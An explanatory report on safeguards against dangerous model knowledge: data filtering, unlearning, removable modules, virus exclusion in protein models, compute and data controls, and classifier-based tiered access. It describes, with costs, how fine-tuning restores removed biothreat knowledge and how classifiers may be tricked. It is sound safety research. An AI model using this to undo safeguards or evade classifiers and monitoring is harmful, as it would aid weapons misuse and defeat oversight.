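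The researchers compared token and document filters that removed from 3% to 50% of the text. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the token filter did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology. Models learn even from small fragments of text. In earlier work, Radford had found that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text and training a larger model, which can learn the retained subjects from what is left. But in their tests, removing more text made the models worse at everything.

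### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, they report that removing tokens caused a compute slowdown on medicine of more than 7,000-fold, while filtering documents caused one of about 30-fold.

The figures depend on *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. The researchers measured the filtered model's loss on medical papers, then worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. After token removal, an unfiltered model would need only about one 7,000th of the computation the filtered model had used, so the filtered model had learned only as much medicine as a tiny unfiltered model would.

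Someone can recover the knowledge with far less than 7,000 times the compute by fine-tuning the filtered model on medical text. The delay in years also depends on how fast computing power and algorithms improve, so it can't be read from this figure alone.

The 7,000 figure is also less certain than the 30. The researchers increased the training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the size, and the largest model used roughly 870 times as much as the smallest. A model using 7,000 times less compute than the largest would therefore be smaller than any unfiltered model they trained. The figure appears to come from extending a trend line beyond the data, which justifies little more precision than "thousands of times."

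More practical tests gave similar results. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and no worse on other subjects. When asked health questions in ordinary language, they usually produced nonsense; one filtered model, for example, described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

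### Why removing knowledge after training is easier to undo

*Unlearning* alters a finished model, trained on unfiltered data, to suppress its knowledge of one subject. It's attractive because the developer doesn't have to train a new model from scratch. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model further so that text on that subject produces scrambled internal activity, while its activity on other text stays much the same. Circuit breaking, which *Deep Ignorance* used for comparison, works similarly.

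Unlearning can look as good as filtering if nobody tampers with the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on their multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the version without answer options. Filtering's advantage appears once someone fine-tunes the model on the missing subject.

In the Wikipedia experiment, a model treated with RMU regained its original level in biology after training on 13 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models needed 85 million tokens with the weak filter and 92 million with the strict one. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap for their largest models, where recovery from token removal took 13 times as much text as recovery from RMU. Recovery from document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as recovery from RMU.

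*Deep Ignorance* reports the largest of these attacks. Its filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Circuit breaking failed even when the fine-tuning text was harmless and unrelated to biology, so a business that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could restore the suppressed knowledge by accident. The same harmless fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models' biothreat scores.

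The likely reason is that unlearning hides knowledge without removing it. The model has already developed internal mechanisms for handling the subject, and a short period of extra training makes only a small change, which is all that fine-tuning has to undo. A filtered model never developed those mechanisms, so it has to learn the subject. Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. Their RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually.

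The protection from filtering is still far from permanent. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 305 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in the models' original training, and took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune a model for a hundred steps could almost certainly continue for thousands. They think collecting good text to train on would be harder. The data and questions for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.

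The cost of retraining a model to restore the knowledge might stop a lone amateur, but it wouldn't stop a government or a well-funded group. With an open-weight model, one success may also be enough, because whoever retrains it can share the result.

Filtering and unlearning may also be proportionally easier to undo in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that as their models grew, the fine-tuning needed to fully recover the targeted knowledge shrank as a share of the original training. The share shrank faster for unlearned models than for filtered ones, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew.

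Researchers have tried to make filtered models harder to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the biothreat documents with false information and added them to the training data, hoping that this would slow relearning more than filtering alone. The false documents slowed relearning slightly at best, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat test. *DETER* (2026) instead uses the text that a filter would discard to suppress the model's knowledge of the subject during pretraining.

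### Confining a subject to a removable part of the network

Data filtering has two drawbacks. A vaccine researcher can't use the filtered model for the withheld subject, so a company that wants to serve both the public and vetted scientists must train two models. And if the filter misses a hazardous document, the model still learns from it. Newer methods keep the hazardous text in the training data but steer what the model learns from it into a part of the network that the developer can delete.

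Shilov and colleagues call their version selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer for the forget domain. In the Wikipedia model, this was 64 of 4,096 processing units and one of 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other. Training on biology text then adjusts only the reserved part. On some text that is clearly not biology, they switch the reserved part off so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text trains the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

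The method works well even when some labels are missing. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text also tends to change that part most. The researchers tested this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A model trained with data filtering would have learned from all of it. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, their model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens.

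On Wikipedia, selective gradient masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter. An unfiltered model could have matched the remaining knowledge with 99% less computation. The equivalent loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. But masking also caused a 5 to 6% loss on general knowledge, where filtering had brought a gain. Recovering the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens, the same as after strict filtering. The main advantage of masking over filtering is therefore that it tolerates bad labels, but the model learns everything else more slowly.

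*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to a large shared core. Virology text always trains the virology module but only sometimes trains the core. The company can then leave the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. With four modules, it can offer 16 combinations from a single training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

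To compare models, Roland and colleagues use a *compute ratio*:

CR(M, D) = L<sub>D</sub><sup>−1</sup>(ℓ(M, D)) ÷ L<sub>D</sub><sup>−1</sup>(ℓ(B, D))

Here M is the model under test, B is an ordinary model trained on all the data, D is a set of texts on one subject, and ℓ is a finished model's loss on D. The learning curve L<sub>D</sub> gives B's loss on D after any number of training steps, and its inverse, L<sub>D</sub><sup>−1</sup>, gives the step at which B reached a given loss.

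Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers falls to 2.4 at step 30,000 and 2.0 by the end. A GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 2.4 on the same papers. Its compute ratio is 30,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.3, so it contains about as much virology knowledge as the ordinary model did 30% of the way through training. The ideal ratio is 0 for removed subjects and at least 1 for everything else.

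The conversion is useful because equal drops in loss aren't equally hard to achieve. Any model can cut its loss from 10 to 9 with very little training, but cutting it from 3 to 2 takes a great deal. The slowdown is the reciprocal of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.3 is a slowdown of about 3.3 times, and a 7,000-fold slowdown is a ratio of about 0.00014. But these numbers can't show which method removes more knowledge, because the two studies used different subjects and drew their learning curves differently.

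Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on a small model trained on simple children's stories, where the forget domains were themes such as alien encounters. The ratio on removed themes was 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering. Neither is very low, probably because stories on different themes share most of their language. After brief fine-tuning on the missing themes, the ratios rose to 0.86 and 0.87. For a model trained on all the themes and then subjected to unlearning, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its level before unlearning.

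A more realistic test used models of 800 million parameters. The researchers trained them on web text, code and scientific papers, and drew 1% of the data from four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM did about as well as filtering at both keeping and removing subjects. It needed one training run to cover five combinations of subjects, while filtering needed five.

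GRAM did much better than filtering when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. The ratio on the core material was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering.

A simpler alternative came close to GRAM in most tests. It trains the core on filtered data, freezes it, then adds a small set of weights for each special subject. But it did no better than filtering when labels were missing, and its performance usually dropped when several subjects were switched on at once.

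The last experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology kept and the other three subjects removed. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell, while the ratios on core text and virology stayed fairly steady. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also learn the facts of each subject, which they can learn only from the missing text.

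The trend is encouraging, but it rests on a single run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's result for virology was also well above the trend, which the researchers attribute to their settings. The larger models resisted fine-tuning better too, but they faced an easier test. The simulated attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, which is a much weaker attack on a model trained on 100 billion tokens than on one trained on 1 billion.

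GRAM also protects less against theft than filtering, which keeps the hazardous subject out of the model. A company that serves several versions from one GRAM network has to store all the modules, so a thief who copies the whole network gets the virology module along with the rest.

### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

The largest models in these experiments, from *Deep Ignorance*, each took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 260 times as much compute. A filter might work better or worse at that size than in small models.

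Two studies found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew, over a nearly 30-fold range of sizes in one and a 100-fold range in the other. However, Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. If hazardous text works the same way, a filter that misses 2% of it will become less effective as models grow, because larger models are trained on more text and the missed 2% will contain more documents. Rathi and Radford accept that their trend could reverse once models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

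They also had the advantage of labelling their training data with models much more capable than the ones they were training. A frontier company would have to label data for its next model with its current one, because nobody has a model much more capable than the next frontier model.

The stand-in subjects were probably easier to filter than the real hazards. Medicine and biology are large fields with distinctive vocabularies, and Spanish is very easy to recognise. Text that would help someone build a weapon is much rarer and looks like the ordinary science around it. Because it's rare, a precise filter could remove it without much damage to anything else, but each missed document would matter more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) separately tests protein models, which raise different questions because they learn from biological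 sequences instead of prose.

A more serious limit is that the experiments measured knowledge, not the ability to act on it. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge, and the other studies mostly measured how well a model predicts text. GRAM's cybersecurity material, for example, consisted of academic papers on security, networks, operating systems and cryptography, while ordinary program code stayed in the core. Switching off the cybersecurity module makes the model worse at predicting security papers, but the researchers did not test whether it makes the model worse at breaking into a computer.

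Filtering the training data might not make much difference to a model's hacking ability, because Claude Opus 5's skill at finding software flaws seems to have come from ordinary programming, which a filter would leave in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two related open questions, whether filtering can limit skills as closely intertwined as attacking and defending computers, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

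*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, draws a similar boundary. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which need no special knowledge. If so, filtering is much better suited to knowledge of biological weapons than to knowledge of hacking.

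Even for facts, a filter controls only what the model remembers, so the model can still use information supplied in the prompt. The *Deep Ignorance* team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them resist answering even with the abstract, but no combination of defences held when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

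Most leading models can now search the web, so this is a large gap. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because if it can find the information with a search tool, so can the person using it. That seems right for a single fact, but it's less convincing for a model that can read hundreds of papers in an afternoon, put the relevant parts together and explain why an experiment failed. A company could also make use of the gap by keeping the sensitive papers in a separate library and letting the model consult them only when it works for vetted users.

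Stronger reasoning weakens filters in the same way, because a model can derive some of what it never read. Rathi and Radford think a filter would still help, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to work through the problem at length in writing, which gives monitoring software more chances to detect the attempt. Such monitoring only works while the company runs the model and can read its reasoning.

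Frontier developers also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. A model can learn skills this way that no document describes, so filtering documents can't keep it from learning them. None of the four experiments included reinforcement learning. The *Deep Ignorance* models hadn't learned to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether later training would strengthen or erode the separation between modules.

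In a simple test of later training, Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Token filtering may therefore make it easier to train a model to refuse questions on the filtered subject, at least when the model only has to recognise that the subject is unfamiliar.

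Better evidence would be expensive, because a company would have to train two very large models that differ only in their data to measure a filter properly at the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as costly, error-prone and slow to give results.

Companies have also published little about the filters they already use. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific about one recent language model, whose developers removed duplicate text, sexual material and sensitive personal information, but postponed filters for individual harms until future models.

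## Limiting biological design models

Unlike frontier AI companies, developers of biological design models often publish what they filtered out of their training data. Many of these models are also small enough for outsiders to train twice, once with the filter and once without.

A biological design model learns from biological sequences much as a language model learns from text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists can write as a string of letters, one for each of the roughly 20 common kinds. A genome is a much longer string written in the four letters of DNA. During training, a *protein language model* predicts hidden letters in protein sequences and so learns what working proteins have in common. Scientists use the trained model to predict how a protein will fold or how a mutation will affect it. Some models can also propose new proteins or stretches of genome.

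Biohub's *ESM3* describes one of the largest biological design models, which has 98 billion parameters and works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins together. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, as described in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Evo 2 can help classify mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and can write DNA as long as a yeast chromosome.

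Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, warns that biological models could soon make it possible to design pathogens more dangerous than those found in nature. These models might let experts do something new, whereas the main worry about chatbots is that they might help more people do what experts can already do.

In theory, biological design models are the best candidates for a targeted restriction. They do one kind of work, so restricting them would not affect the use of AI in law, teaching or software. The hazardous data is also easy to find, because databases record which organism each sequence came from. However, a restriction would hinder research into viruses, including work on vaccines.

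### Leaving viruses out of training

The usual safeguard is to leave data on certain viruses out of the training data. ESM3-open is a smaller version of ESM3 that anyone can download. Its developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Brixi and colleagues removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

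The Evo 2 team tested whether the exclusion had worked. The model was poor at predicting the genomes of the excluded viruses, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the team tried to make it produce such proteins, the output was effectively random. But the team warned that further training for a specific task might bypass the safeguard. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a later paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, supports this warning. It reports that additional training improved Evo 2's predictions about human viruses.

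These tests couldn't show how much the exclusion had weakened the model, because nobody had trained a version of Evo 2 with the viruses left in. Protein models also tend to do worse on viruses whether or not their developers filter the training data. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) found that models in the ESM family represent viral proteins separately from other proteins, whether the training data excluded them, as with ESM3-open, or just contained few of them. A low score on viruses is therefore weak evidence that a filter worked.

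### The same model with and without viruses

In October 2026, Aaron Maiwald, Roderick McNeill and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published the missing comparison between filtered and unfiltered training in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained ESM-2, a widely used protein language model, from scratch at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one version on all the data and others on filtered data.

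The widest of the four filters removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. The next removed only the viral proteins. The third removed only proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the narrowest removed only those from viruses that infect humans. Because training is expensive, the team used only the two widest filters for the largest model.

The researchers then gave the models three tests: guessing hidden amino acids, ranking mutations by their effect on a protein, and predicting which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

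Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins. The widest filter raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.161 nats on viral proteins. On other proteins, no filter changed any model's loss by more than 0.008 nats.

The researchers compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results, where a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements, while its results on 186 non-viral sets stayed about the same. The removal also made the largest model 2.8 percentage points less precise at predicting contacts within viral proteins and 0.6 points more precise on other proteins.

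Filtering reduced performance on viruses more in larger models. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. On non-viral mutations, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one. In the two-part model of a skill, the 36% figure is close to a measure of general ability's contribution. Roughly a third of the improvement on viruses came without any viral data, whereas Claude Opus 5 gained nearly all of its skill at finding software flaws without cyber training.

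However, the average effect was spread unevenly across viruses. A single family accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's extra loss on hidden amino acids. The unfiltered models had performed best on that family, so their performance had the most room to fall. It was also the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering had worsened performance on mutations. For many other viruses, ESM-2 may have had little skill to lose.

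A narrow filter achieved much of what a wide one did. Removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses cut 0.11% of the database entries, while the widest filter cut 4.8%, about 42 times as many. In a model with 650 million parameters, the widest filter reduced performance on viral proteins by only 1.6 times as much as the narrow one. Wider filtering helped more in larger models. The damage was also mostly limited to the removed families, so a developer could leave out one group of viruses and keep most of the model's performance on the others.

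### The price of undoing the filter

Maiwald and colleagues then measured how much computation it took to bring the filtered models back to the level of the unfiltered ones. The most expensive case, hidden amino acids at 3 billion parameters, took 14 to 24 exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP). That is 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or 47 to 79 US dollars at $4 an hour. Retraining made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viruses.

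The estimate leaves out the cost of finding suitable data, but that cost matters less here than for language models because most of the relevant protein data is already public. By the same kind of estimate, undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, but the right text is hard to assemble.

The compute needed for recovery does rise with model size. Recovering performance on hidden amino acids took less than 0.5 exaFLOP at 150 million parameters and between 4.1 and 4.6 exaFLOP at 650 million. Larger models improved more with each step of retraining, but they had more performance to regain. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite trend in language models, where recovery took a smaller share of the original training data as models grew.

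The team suggests that the cost of recovery could become an obstacle for much larger models. Evo 2, for example, used about 400 times as much training compute as the largest ESM-2 model in the study. If the cost rose in proportion, it would be about $30,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a funded laboratory. The two models have different designs, so the true figure could be very different.

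The evidence has other limits. The team trained each model only once, for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, and tested only one model design, which is relatively weak on viruses. Longer training would probably have made the filter look more effective, since the gap was still growing when training stopped. There may also be easier ways to undo the filter than the one tried. None of the tests measures the ability to cause harm, and nobody has worked out how much a given change in a mutation score adds to the risk of a dangerous virus.

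### Published and closed models

If a developer publishes the weights, this kind of filter stops people who use the model unmodified, but it delays a competent user with the right data by perhaps a day. The filter is very selective because it barely affects non-viral biology, but the delay is too short to matter much against anyone determined.

That covers a large share of the field, because developers typically release specialised biological models with open weights. The Evo 2 team published its weights, code and training data so that others could check and build on the work. Keeping such models closed would therefore be a bigger change for biologists than the filter.

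A filter is more useful in a closed model because users can't retrain the model to restore the missing knowledge, unless someone steals the weights or the company offers retraining as a service without checking customers' data. The company can also restrict how the model is used. The public website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, blocks certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*. A vaccine laboratory could still get access to an unfiltered version after vetting. In a January 2026 report for NTI, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed rules for such access that would match the checks on users to the risk of each tool, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026).

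A developer that plans to publish a model eventually still has some time to test it before release. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that these tests should account for what the model could do once someone gives it more biological data. Judging by the ESM-2 evidence, testing only the filtered model would greatly understate the capabilities users could soon have.

### Why a general compute limit misses these models

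The rule of thumb for training compute, six times parameters times tokens, shows how small these models are. The largest model in the ESM-2 study had 3 billion parameters and trained on about 315 billion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3.15 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. The ESM-2 model used about 1,800 times less compute. A limit low enough to prevent ESM-2 would also have prevented the *Deep Ignorance* language models, which used four times as much compute as ESM-2 and came from research into making AI safer.

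Other biological models also fall below the European figure. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) estimates that RoseTTAFold, a popular model for predicting protein structures, took at most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train and would have cost about $10,000. Brixi and colleagues give estimates for several larger models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10<sup>25</sup> | Above 10<sup>23</sup>? |
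|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | at most 3.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.004% | No |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters, as retrained in 2026 | 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.06% | No |
| Evo 1 | 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.13% | No |
| xTrimo | 6.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6% | Yes |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 11% | Yes |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 23% | Yes |

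Undoing a filter takes even less compute. The ESM-2 estimate is at most 24 exaFLOP, less than 1/400,000 of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, an older AI chip, can perform 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at full speed. That is about eight times the upper estimate for undoing the filter. To prevent such retraining through compute limits, a government would have to monitor individual chips.

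A general compute limit might still reduce the danger indirectly. Biological design tools are hard to use well, and RAND, a research organisation, warns that language-model agents that can run them could reduce the expertise needed. Those agents depend on large general models, whose development a compute limit would slow. The limit would then delay the spread of design skills to non-experts, but it would do very little about trained biologists who already know how to use the tools.

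### A separate threshold for biology

US President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a lower compute threshold for biological models than for general ones. It covered general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10<sup>23</sup>. The order allowed both kinds, but developers had to tell the government about their plans, protect the weights and share the results of safety tests.

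In early 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found only one model that appeared to meet the lower threshold. By the time of Evo 2 there were at least three, all in the table above.

Heim and Koessler doubted that the threshold made sense. A compute threshold is useful if more compute reliably means more risk, and researchers had little evidence of that for biological models. Data quality matters much more for highly specialised tools than for general models. These tools also need about 100 times less compute, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover very many developers. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold might suit large models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, but the evidence for those models was also limited.

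The ESM-2 study strengthens the objection about data. The order would have required a report on Evo 2, whose developers had removed the viruses most relevant to human health from its training data, but not on a 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 trained with every virus included. Because the threshold only triggered a report, a false alarm would have done little harm, but the same threshold would have been a poor basis for a ban.

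President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which set a new AI policy and contains no compute thresholds. His administration has since encouraged the use of scientific data in AI. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) cites the Genesis Mission, a White House project announced in late 2025 to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets.

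### Controlling the data

If data matters more than compute, a government could restrict the data. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this may be one of the most effective controls, because computing power and code are easy to get, while new biological measurements take money, equipment and expertise. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what a model could learn from it.

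| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biology | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed accounts, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that could infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval for each use |
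| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also keep the weights of any model trained inside it. These systems have not yet had to support large-scale AI training, which would be expensive.

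An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules in the United States, and the rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Scientists would get a decision by a fixed deadline and could appeal it. Bloomfield and colleagues want these protections because committees that control access to human genetic data sometimes take months to decide, and scientists complain that their decisions seem arbitrary.

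The proposal covers only newly created data. Axios notes that high-risk data can't be recalled once it is on the open web. Excluding existing data leaves a large gap, because public data was enough to undo the ESM-2 filters. The controls would have more effect on new laboratory measurements that link changes in a virus to changes in how it behaves. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need such measurements to learn the most dangerous skills. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this approach works well enough.

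The ESM-2 results give the idea some support. The models needed data from a virus family to become good at it, and did not carry the skill over from other families. If that also holds for more dangerous skills, withholding data on a few families could limit even open models. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers could then publish models with less worry, since users would lack the data to restore the missing skills.

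The idea has support among scientists, though less than some reports suggest. Axios says that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. According to the abstract of *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a *Science* article on the same proposal, they instead endorsed an earlier statement against AI misuse that called for controls on data access in general.

Open access helps scientists check and build on each other's work, and delays can do harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the access levels were already in force in January 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before the World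 Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but a panel would have to recognise the outbreak as significant before anyone knew how far it would spread. The post's author, who likes the framework, thinks the exception must work quickly and without committee deliberation. It could be written to take effect automatically when a new human virus appears, but this would release the data when it might be most useful to an attacker.

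Yassif says it is also an open question whether the controls should cover only data on human pathogens or much more. Most research on viruses has little to do with human disease. Protein Set Transformer is a model for studying the diversity of viruses in nature, and its developers judged its risk to be low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. Yet Level 1 would require a managed account for access to new data on any virus that infects plants or insects.

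In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes controlled access as a way to help innovation, because American biological data sits in separate collections that don't work well together. A shared system with common standards might give approved researchers more usable data than they have now. It would help much less in countries that refused to join. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

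### How much chatbots helped novices

A harmful design is of little use to someone who can't make it in a laboratory. The best evidence on whether general chatbots help people with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

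The study randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The companies' safety filters were off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The chatbot group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

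Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This most likely reflects a modest benefit, but it is also consistent with no benefit or with more than a doubling in the likelihood of success.

The trial was also much less sensitive than planned, because so few people finished. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that chatbots had no effect.

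The trial did expose an obstacle that data filters don't affect, the difficulty of learning manual lab techniques. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, probably because these techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. If novices fail mainly at handling cells and equipment, removing virology papers from a chatbot's training data will prevent less harm than tests of the chatbot's knowledge suggest.

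The real task would be harder in some ways than the study, which gave participants a stocked laboratory and never required them to join the steps into one project. But the participants were beginners at using AI as well as at biology, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image to the model. A trained biologist might get much more from the same models. The models are also now more than a year old. They often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, in which hardly anyone succeeded, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer such errors.

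## Restricting who may use a capability: the case of cyber-offence

Data filters work best on rare specialist knowledge, but hacking depends mostly on ordinary programming. Anthropic could hardly have kept Claude Opus 5 from learning to find software flaws without making it worse at writing code. Many customers also want this skill. The people who maintain a web browser have to find its flaws before criminals do, and both groups search in much the same way. Defenders even write exploits, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and serious.

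AI companies therefore leave the skill in the model and restrict who can use it. Under *tiered access*, vetted users get a capability that the public doesn't. This works only while the company runs the model on servers it controls, where it can read each request and cut off a customer.

### How a company sorts requests

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company restricts its public model, Claude Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and the model's responses. If they detect a risky cyber task, they stop Fable 5 from answering and pass the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic tells the user when this happens.

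The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as a request to look for vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic adds a "safety margin" by blocking requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. A user who tricks the classifiers will often get through only requests within this margin and gain nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

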